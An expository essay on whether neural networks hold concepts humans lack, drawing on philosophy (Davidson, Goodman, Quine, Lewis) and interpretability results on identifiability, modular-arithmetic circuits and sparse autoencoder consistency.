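Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts machines and humans seem to share (M∩H) would differ on careful inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers described in 2017, whose activation matched human judgements of positive and negative text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M. The new word helps researchers remember that this machine concept partly overlaps with a human one, instead of assuming from the word "sentiment" that the neuron shares the rest of our concept.

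Whether the neuron needs its own word depends on how its classifications differ from ours. Suppose they match readers' judgments on 90% of film reviews. If the mismatches are random, "sentiment, with some error" describes the neuron well enough. If they are nearly all sarcastic reviews classified as praise, the neuron responds to a different property, which a new word could name. Any two people's concepts of sentiment would also differ if examined closely enough, and we don't coin a word for each person. So the claim needs a threshold for how large a difference must be to count. New labels can also create the opposite bias, by leading researchers to overlook real similarities.

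Hewitt and colleagues also want new words because a successful word is specific enough to inform a listener and general enough to reuse. A complete account of a network's calculations is too detailed to reuse, while the remark that AlphaZero readily gives up pieces for a better position is too vague to help anyone control or trust the system. Words can also be combined with other words. If good_M is a model's concept of a good answer, and people find that it matches theirs except in length, they can ask for a good_M answer that is also short. This proposal is more modest than the one Kim made in a 2022 talk. She called for a language that, according to AIhub, would probably not resemble any human language and would vary with the task.

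### Will scale or longer descriptions do instead?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts won't close on its own. One objection is that M∩H has already grown, since language models that could barely produce a coherent paragraph a few years ago now write poems and code, and that larger models will perhaps extend it until nothing is left outside. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people will remain unable to reason about adversarial inputs, such as a prompt in which one meaningless word drastically changes the answer. They also think superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, because such machines by definition do things we don't yet know how to do.

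The first reply is a forecast. The image classifiers that learned from several resolutions at once give some reason to doubt it, because people could recognise the changes that fooled them. The second reply confuses abilities with concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers far better than any person, but it uses no arithmetic that people lack. The objection still fails, for a different reason. When machines acquire human concepts, M∩H grows and H−M, the set of concepts only humans have, shrinks, but M−H need not change. A machine could learn every human concept and keep adding others that humans lack.

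Another objection is that we don't need new words because we can always write a longer description with the old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but reply that long descriptions stifle communication. Without the word "house", we would have to explain the idea every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

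If a description always exists, machine concepts lie within the span of human language, and "can't understand" in the paper's title is too strong. But names keep descriptions short when concepts build on each other. If each concept is defined by ten simpler ones, a definition that uses their names takes only ten words. Without names, the description grows tenfold with each level and reaches 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, after five levels. Nobody can keep a novel in mind while watching a game of Go, so we can't use a concept that we can describe only at that length.

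### Three grades of foreignness

Humans can lack a machine's concept in several senses. For some concepts, they may lack only a short name for something that is easy to describe, just as English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness, often in company.

Humans may need practice or teaching to learn other concepts. Hewitt and colleagues want neologisms for concepts in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as the region between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. They cite the chess grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero. Whatever lay behind move 37 probably belongs in this region too. The KataGo developer says that if today's professionals see such moves differently, it is mostly because of practice with Go programs and the playing styles that followed, and much less because of reasons they could state.

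Some machine concepts might also be impossible for humans to learn, however long we study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts. An alien concept is one that a machine can understand but its human interpreter cannot. It plays a causal role in the machine's computation and is "effectively untranslatable" into human terms.

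Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They regard some version of this as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal causal mechanisms. They also restate the conjecture as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory; in its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for the principle.

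Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest how one might argue for the principle. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can explain any other mind of the same class, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. But simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it. They stress that we already know every weight in a network and can compute its output for any input, yet its behaviour still puzzles us. Proving the principle would require defining a class of minds that can *explain* each other, which they leave to future work. The weak form of the principle may also be too weak to help with safety, since people could understand 95% of a model's behaviour and miss the part that does harm.

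### Do concepts become clearer and then stranger?

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a conjecture about when alien concepts would appear, stressing that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient gives the effect of one variable. Larger models are harder to interpret because, in Olah's view, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Around human-level performance, their concepts start to become less like ours, staying crisp but growing "quite alien".

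Olah's evidence for the rise is his experience that better models have clearer concepts. For instance, he finds the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet. The fall is a guess. A newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, contains a similar prediction, made without knowledge of Olah's, that systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people can understand. This is hard to test without a way to measure whether a system is ten times as intelligent as a person.

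A single curve probably also hides differences between kinds of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's existential risk website, argues that a concept like "dog" is unlikely to become alien, because there may be no better way to predict what people count as a dog than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to become alien, since people keep replacing them. Our physics is very different from that of the ancient Greeks, though our concept of a dog is much the same. The essay also predicts that machines will invent special-purpose concepts, as people did with "pawn", which nobody would think of without chess. If this is right, a system could be past the peak in physics while its concepts of everyday objects stay close to ours.

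But new physics need not be beyond human grasp. The essay imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. Students today learn the theory in a few years, so the physicist struggles because the listeners lack training.

### Could we recognise a wholly alien scheme?

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that we can make sense of a completely alien set of concepts. He attacked the idea that different people or cultures might organise experience in ways that nobody can translate into each other. He associated conceptual schemes with languages, so a completely alien scheme would be a language we could not translate at all.

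Davidson argued that we can call something a scheme that fits the world only if we suppose that its sentences are largely true. But we don't understand truth in another language independently of translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and we state that condition by translating the sentence. We therefore can't make sense of the description "largely true but untranslatable", and without it we have no grounds for saying that the aliens have a conceptual scheme.

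It is similarly difficult to show that a network holds a concept humans lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property Z. The activations must carry information about Z, the network must use that information, and an investigator must be able to make the network mistake an input for one with Z by copying in activations from elsewhere. To check any of these, the investigator has to know which inputs have Z, and nobody knows that for an alien concept. An investigator could still show that removing some direction harms the network's performance and that no human label predicts when the direction is active. But a direction that mixes several ordinary features would give the same result, so the investigator couldn't tell an alien concept from a mixture that researchers had not yet separated.

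Davidson's argument applies less directly to machines than to speakers, because a direction in a network doesn't assert anything. AlphaGo's wins also give us a reason to credit it with knowledge before we translate any of its internal states. Davidson could answer that we recognise those wins only because we share the rules and the aim of Go, so we have already interpreted a good deal. That seems right, but it rules out only a machine that shares none of our concepts.

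Even one machine concept that humans lack could cause practical problems. A hospital might understand nearly all the concepts in a diagnostic network but still be unable to predict which patients it will misdiagnose, because one important direction in the network has no human equivalent.

Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation, and concluded that we can't sharply separate differences in concepts from differences in belief. If a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", the friend may have misjudged where the mast stands or may use the word differently, and no general principle settles which. Likewise, a network that counts sarcastic reviews as praise may have a different concept of sentiment, or it may have our concept and be bad at sarcasm. This makes it hard to say exactly what belongs in M−H, but the hospital's problem is the same whether we call the difference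 one of concepts or of beliefs.

Hubinger thinks interpretability falls at the end of Olah's curve only because the overseer is human, and that it might keep rising, or at least level off, for an "amplified" overseer, such as a person with AI assistants. The assistants would in effect translate the stronger machine's concepts for us. Davidson considered a similar chain, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we could know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. With machines we can at least check an assistant's explanation by using it to predict what the stronger machine will do on new inputs. If the predictions fail, we know the explanation is wrong, but not whether a better one exists that we could understand.

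## The view that no single decomposition is the right one

The natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that machines hold alien concepts both assume that a mind has one particular set of elements, which an investigator could in principle find. Some philosophers doubt this, and think the question of which basis a mind really uses may have no answer until someone says what the description is for. A glazier who cuts windows describes them by width and height, while a merchant who charges by area starts from area, and both descriptions are correct. Several theorems about learning from data suggest a similar conclusion.

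### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour words *grue* and *bleen* to show that evidence doesn't determine which concepts we should use. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future moment t, or blue and not examined before t. Bleen has the same definition with green and blue swapped.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first new emerald examined after t should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

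Neither "grue" nor "green" is simpler until we choose a starting vocabulary, so we can't dismiss grue as a trick just because its definition mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen. That language mirrors ours exactly, except that "green" is the word that needs a time in its definition.

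Arithmetic makes the symmetry easy to see. Let c be 0 for green and 1 for blue, let τ be 0 for things examined before t and 1 for everything else, and let g be 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. If we count 1 + 1 as 0, then:

g = c + τ

c = g + τ

The pairs (c, τ) and (g, τ) contain the same information, like the two records of a rectangle. But here the choice between them affects what a learner predicts. A learner who expects emeralds to keep the same c will predict a green emerald after t, while one who expects them to keep the same g will predict a blue one.

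Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words that pick out the same things, in many more past predictions. This makes the right choice of concepts depend on the history of a language, so a learner with a different history could have different entrenched concepts. Goodman later claimed that conflicting true descriptions, such as "the Earth is at rest" and "the Earth moves", are true of different worlds. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people make descriptions, not the things they describe. We can accept several bases without settling that dispute, because width and height don't conflict with area and aspect ratio.

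The grue example shows that evidence doesn't determine which basis a learner uses. A particular learner may still have one, and we could test for it by waiting until after time t and seeing whether green or blue emeralds surprise it.

### Gavagai

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even a complete record of people's behaviour would not settle what their words refer to. He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also refer to the attached parts of a rabbit or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

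The linguist could point at the ears, then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Since the ears and the tail are different parts, a "yes" would rule out "rabbit part" as a translation, but only if the local word that the linguist translates as "same" does mean "same". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes. The linguist can therefore keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of "same", much as we can rotate a representation and compensate by rotating the weights applied to it.

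Quine concluded that we cannot find out which translation is right, and that there is no fact to find. His conclusion depends on the premise that meaning is nothing more than dispositions to behave, which many philosophers reject. We also know more about a network than Quine's linguist knows about the speaker, because we can read every weight. The weights determine what the network computes, but whether they also single out one set of directions depends on the network's design and training. Even if they do, the same direction would be active for rabbits, attached rabbit parts and rabbit stages.

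### Why observations alone can't recover the factors

Machine learning researchers face a version of this problem. They often assume that a few separate factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each picture, and try to recover those factors from the pictures without labels. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one true factor changes only one of its coordinates.

Suppose a factory makes rectangles by drawing two numbers, z₁ and z₂, independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It uses them as log width and log height, measured from a standard rectangle. The probability density of a rectangle is:

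p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the rectangles is a round cloud. Now describe the same rectangles with axes at 45 degrees to the old ones:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are log area and log aspect ratio, rescaled. Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density has the same formula in the new coordinates, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians. A second factory that drew area and aspect ratio independently would produce the same mixture of rectangles. A learner that saw only the rectangles couldn't tell the factories apart, however many it saw. If it represented them by width and height, its representation would be disentangled for the first factory and entangled for the second, where a change in area alone changes both width and height.

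We might hope that this happens only because a Gaussian cloud is round. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that it happens for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Their construction has four steps:

1. Replace the value of each factor with its percentile, so that every factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
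2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. The cloud is now round.
3. Rotate the cloud, using a matrix with no zero entries so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The cloud regains its original shape, but the points have moved within it, and every new factor now depends on every old one. To complete the second model, we give each moved point the picture it had before. Both models then produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. There are infinitely many suitable rotations, so there are infinitely many rival sets of factors.

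Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods designed to disentangle those factors. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without the true labels, there seemed to be no way to tell which models had succeeded. These results fit the theorem, though all six methods were variants of one kind of network, the variational autoencoder.

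The theorem has limited force because it treats all ways of turning factors into pictures as equally plausible. A model with scrambled factors may need a very complicated procedure to draw a simple picture, and a learner that favours simple procedures would avoid that model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly concedes that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. To find those factors, a learner therefore needs a preference among solutions that matches the structure of the world.

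### Objectives that fix the span and leave the basis free

Learners that predict something specific, such as the next word of a text, are more constrained. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), turn each possible answer y into a vector g(y), and score each answer by a dot product:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

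The sum is over all possible answers y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last layer's representation of it, and g(y) is a learned vector for y, which is a word or piece of a word.

Suppose that two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for everything. Compare the probabilities of two answers, a and b. The sum cancels when we divide one by the other, and taking logarithms leaves:

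f′(x) · [g′(a) − g′(b)] = f(x) · [g(a) − g(b)]

Each pair of answers gives one linear equation of this kind. If the representations have M dimensions and we can find M pairs whose differences are linearly independent in both models, we can solve the equations to get f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every x. This requires at least M + 1 possible answers, which a language model with tens of thousands of word pieces easily has.

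Two models that agree in all their predictions therefore have the same span, so any property that a weighted sum can read from one representation can be read from the other with different weights. But the predictions can't determine A, because a change in g can always cancel its effect. For example, suppose f consists of the base-2 logs of width and height, so that an 8-by-2 rectangle is (3, 1). An answer with the vector (1, 2) then scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If f′ consists of log area and log aspect ratio instead, the rectangle is (4, 2), and changing the answer's vector to (1.5, −0.5) gives the same score, 4 × 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 5.

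The transformation A can stretch or skew the space as well as rotate it, so even the distances between representations can differ. Huh and colleagues' idealised learner compares observations with one another using a single function. This fixes the dot products, so its representations can vary only by rotation or reflection. A model with separate vectors for inputs and answers is less constrained.

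Real models don't agree perfectly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close their representations come to being linearly related. They gave about 2,000 sentences to four sizes of GPT-2 and looked for linear maps between the representations. The last layers were more linearly related than earlier layers, as we would expect from the theorem, which covers only the last layer. This is a loose test of the theorem because the four models differ in width and don't make identical predictions. In a separate experiment with small image networks, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and the size of the network.

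### What a representation is about

Even if models agreed perfectly, the question of what their internal states represent would remain open. If a state represents whatever causes it, then a state that responds to horses and, on dark nights, to cows represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is never mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem and saw that a theory that can't solve it can't account for error. The causes also form a chain, from the horse to the light it reflects to the image on the retina, and the theory has to explain why the state represents the horse and not the light.

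*The Concept of Representation in ML* concludes that agreement between models can't show that they represent the structure of reality. Even if a thousand networks shared the horse-and-cow state, both readings of that state would still be possible for every one of them.

One family of replies, associated with Ruth Millikan, ties content to function. A state represents horses if its function, established by evolution, is to help an animal deal with horses. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person formed by accident when lightning strikes a swamp, poses a difficulty for this account. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so his thoughts would be about nothing, and neural networks did not evolve either. Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to come from learning and feedback. Swampman's states would then gain content as he interacted with the world, and a trained network's states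 could have content too.

This gives a definite answer in many cases, but the answer can depend on which function we care about. For example, designers might train a stable camera to recognise horses using photographs in which people had mislabelled some dark cows as horses. The training would then reward the network for responding to those cows. The resulting state represents horses-or-dark-cows if its function comes from the feedback the network received, but if its function comes from the designers' aim, it represents horses and its responses to cows are mistakes. An engineer explaining the network's behaviour might prefer the first reading, while a customer whose camera reported a cow as a horse would prefer the second.

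### Natural properties and convex regions

David Lewis answered Goodman by arguing that some starting vocabularies are better than others. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that a small number of properties are perfectly natural. Sharing these properties makes things objectively similar, and physicists try to discover them. Mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. "Green" is therefore more natural than "grue", whose definition needs everything in the definition of "green" plus a clause about time. Lewis also used naturalness against arguments like Quine's. When several interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour, the right one tends to assign the more natural meanings.

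The argument depends on the assumption that the world itself has a preferred vocabulary. If it does, Goodman's symmetry between "green" and "grue" is broken, but the gain for everyday concepts may be small. A definition of "green" in terms of particles and human eyes would be enormous, and the clause that turns it into "grue" would lengthen it only slightly. A learner might also use properties outside the preferred vocabulary.

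Quine's later answer relied on the learner instead. He believed that humans have an innate ability to judge similarity and find natural kinds, as Freiesleben (2023) recounts in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Freiesleben points out that if neural networks develop the same concepts as people, that would suggest that people also form concepts by solving prediction tasks, without needing that innate ability.

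Peter Gärdenfors represented similarity geometrically and proposed that a natural concept is a convex region of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points is also in it. Grue is not convex in a space whose dimensions are hue and the time when someone first examines a thing. If green runs from 0 to 1, turquoise from 1 to 2 and blue from 2 to 3, a green stone with hue 0.5 first examined a year before t is grue, and so is a blue stone with hue 2.5 first examined a year after t. Halfway between them is a turquoise stone first examined at t, which isn't grue.

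But Goodman can redraw the space by recording the hue as before until t and 3 minus the hue from then on. Grue now covers 0 to 1 at all times, which is convex, while green jumps from one end of the scale to the other. So convexity excludes grue only if we have already decided which stones lie between which others. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, notes that psychologists must choose the dimensions of such a space in advance, whereas a network learns its dimensions in training, and these usually have no specific meaning.

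Convexity doesn't select axes either, because an invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight and convex regions convex. If two models meet the conditions of Roeder and colleagues, a region that is convex in one is therefore also convex in the other, even if the models don't share a basis. However, far more regions are convex than anyone would call concepts.

### Assumptions that do fix the axes

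Another way to choose axes is to look at how things can change. Otsuka describes a definition of disentanglement in which we divide an object's possible transformations into separate types, and each part of the representation responds to only one type. We can build any rescaling of a rectangle from horizontal and vertical stretches, which change width and height separately, or from zooms and area-preserving squeezes, which change area and aspect ratio separately. The definition therefore gives different axes depending on which transformations we treat as basic, and people with different purposes might choose differently.

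Identifiability results can avoid this choice by assuming something about the statistics of the sources, the hidden factors behind the observations. The oldest such result, for independent component analysis, assumes that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and that the observations are linear mixtures of them. Suppose log width and log height vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, so that a plot of the rectangles fills a square. A rectangle with the largest possible area must have both the greatest width and the greatest height, which fixes its aspect ratio. Area and aspect ratio are therefore not independent. Width and height are the only independent axes, apart from reordering and rescaling. If the mixing can be nonlinear, however, the four-step construction above applies and the data no longer determine the axes.

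Sparse sources can fix the axes for a different reason. If most rectangles differ from the standard in width alone or height alone, their plot looks like a cross, and the arms of the cross are the axes. Mathematicians have proved more generally that, for linear mixtures, only one dictionary fits the data, up to order and scale, if each observation uses few enough of its elements and the data include enough different combinations. The dictionary can even have more elements than the space has dimensions. These results depend on the assumption that the true elements are rarely active together, but a sparse autoencoder will return a dictionary even if that assumption is false.

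Even in the Gaussian case, observations under varied conditions can single out one decomposition. Suppose a second production line also draws log width and log height independently, but with a variance of 4 for log width and 1 for log height. Two directions, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), are uncorrelated on the original line if a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, and on the new one if 4a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0. Both equations hold only if a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are zero, so one direction must be width and the other height. Similar results exist for some nonlinear mixtures. Roeder and colleagues cite work by Khemakhem and colleagues that gives conditions under which a model's elements are fixed up to the scaling of each one. The factory example assumes that the sources stay independent on each line, that their variances change in different proportions, and that the way they produce observations stays the same.

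Unlike Lewis's natural properties, these assumptions can be partly tested. For example, if no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent, the data are not a linear mixture of independent sources. But the axes also depend on the learner's observations. If the new production line had varied area more than aspect ratio, the same calculation would have produced area and aspect ratio as the axes. A person and a machine that learned from different production lines could therefore recover different bases, each correct for the rectangles that learner had seen.

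## Does a network have a basis of its own?

We can compare human concepts with a network's elements only if the network has elements of its own. If it has none, some descriptions of it may be more useful than others, but none is the network's own. The clearest evidence would be a privileged basis, meaning one determined by the network itself, so that rotating it would change how the network works or how well we can describe it. Researchers have found convincing cases in small networks that do arithmetic. The evidence from large language models is harder to interpret because most of it comes from learned dictionaries, whose contents depend on how researchers train them.

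### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network eventually got nearly all the other sums right too, and the researchers worked out its method from its weights.

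The network places the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network records this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Counting from 0 to 112 takes the point around the circle k times, so each coordinate traces a wave with k cycles. To add b, the network turns the point by the angle wb. Adding 113 turns the point k full times and returns it to where it started, as addition modulo 113 requires.

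1. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine them using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

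The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers come very close. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 shifts the angle by 14 × 8/113 = 112/113 of a turn. This is almost a full turn, so the wrong answer scores 0.998. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4, because its scores at frequencies 35 and 52 are negative.

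Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network actually used this method by ablation, which means removing part of a computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. They also looked at the layer of 512 neurons just before the output, where ten directions should matter if the network uses this method, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing. Most of the neurons had also specialised, with a single frequency explaining over 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512.

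These tests are far stronger than reading a property out of the activations, and they show that the network divides its work by frequency. The network uses five distinct planes, one for each frequency, but the tests don't fix the two axes within each plane. The score in step 3 is a dot product, which rotation leaves unchanged, so we could replace the sine and cosine of one frequency with any other perpendicular pair in the same plane and describe the final step equally well.

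The waves come from the task. Adding b to every number turns each wave into a mixture of only the sine and cosine of its own frequency. Addition therefore splits the space into planes without an investigator choosing them. This fits the definition Otsuka describes, in which the possible transformations of a thing determine the parts of its representation.

Such a network can look very complicated when researchers describe it in a basis other than its own. Earlier researchers studied networks that multiply modulo a prime using the waves suited to addition, and found that every frequency seemed to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks look simple once we reorder the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, 2 × 6 must be the fifth, which is 5, and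 12 does leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network adds these exponents on a circle, much as adding log width and log height gives log area.

### One family, different members

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested whether different networks trained on the same task have the same elements, extending the method from addition to other groups. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. Mathematicians can replace each operation with a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. Each group has a finite list of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. They are called "matrix codes" here to avoid confusion with a network's representations. For addition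 modulo 113, each frequency gives a matrix code in which the number a becomes a rotation by wa.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven mathematical groups, using four random starting points for each pairing of design and group. All the networks turned the inputs into matrices, multiplied them and compared the product with the matrix for each possible answer. But they differed in which codes, or ways of representing the group's elements as matrices, they learned. In a further 50 runs of one design on the rearrangements of five objects, most networks learned two of six codes, usually a one-dimensional code that records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd and a particular four-dimensional code. Some networks learned other codes, or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

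Efficiency alone did not determine which codes the networks learned. They learned a second four-dimensional code less often, even though it would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not the same specific features and circuits (strong universality). An investigator who has found the elements of one network therefore knows which family the next network will draw on, but still has to look inside it to find out which members it uses.

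The family may also extend beyond one type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a network that generates images) trained on pictures of sums.

### What could single out axes in a large network

Nobody has a short formula for predicting the next word of a text, so researchers can't derive the elements of a language model from the symmetry of its task. They have to look for something in the network, its training or its activations that makes some directions special.

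Many layers apply the ReLU function to each neuron separately, so their output depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two neurons receive the values (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that we can reorder the neurons of such a network, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number, without changing the network's function. Even though ReLU acts on each neuron separately, a neuron can still be polysemantic.

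The layers of a transformer pass information to each other through a running vector, the residual stream, which they read from and write to mostly by matrix multiplication. Apart from some details of how the network normalises the vector, we could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs. The stream's coordinate axes are therefore not special by design. Some directions may still be special, because later layers may read only those, as the output layer read only ten directions in the addition network. Rotating the stream would move these directions, but they would be just as important.

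The optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, can also favour certain axes. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, but Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) leads to roughly equal steps along both axes, so the weights move along the direction (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, 1.41), and equal steps along the new axes add up to a movement along the original first axis only. Training with Adam therefore depends on the coordinates, which may lead a network's features to line up with the axes but does not make those features more recognisable to people.

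Sparsity is a property of the activations, so it could single out directions even where the network's wiring does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the theorem that, given enough suitable examples, only one dictionary of directions can fit sufficiently sparse data.

The theorem can call for a very large number of examples. If each activation combines at most k directions, it uses k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k directions from the dictionary. With 16,384 directions and only two active at a time, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ examples, whereas Song and colleagues trained their autoencoders with a dictionary of that size on 500 million pieces of text. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. More examples don't help if two features always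 occur together. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features in practice. They trained two on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, was different. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 features. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if the vector that detects it and the vector that rebuilds it each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding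 vector of the same partner.

Only 42% of the features passed. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The closest available feature in the second dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder could have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

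Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. They attribute the variation to the autoencoder's training objective, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. The results could therefore vary even if the model itself has definite features.

Song and colleagues give examples of this with artificial data whose true features they chose. In one test, the data contained 800 features and the dictionary had room for only 80. Dictionaries from separate runs had an average similarity of 0.60. In another, the data contained 80 features and the dictionary had room for 160. The dictionaries recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but their average similarity to one another was only 0.77. Several directions could closely match the same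 true feature, and different runs learned different ones. So two runs can disagree even when there is a correct set of features to find. This doesn't show that real language models have such a set, since Song and colleagues put the features into their data by hand.

Song and colleagues also found that careful training makes dictionaries for a real model more consistent. Their best autoencoders for Pythia 160M had an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. This is compatible with the 42% in the earlier study, because an average similarity and a proportion of shared features measure different things. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also tried a range of training settings and kept the ones that gave the most consistent results.

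The two teams disagree about which autoencoders are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in those trained with the penalty on coefficients, while Song and colleagues found more consistency in those trained with TopK, which instead caps the number of nonzero coefficients. The teams used different layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

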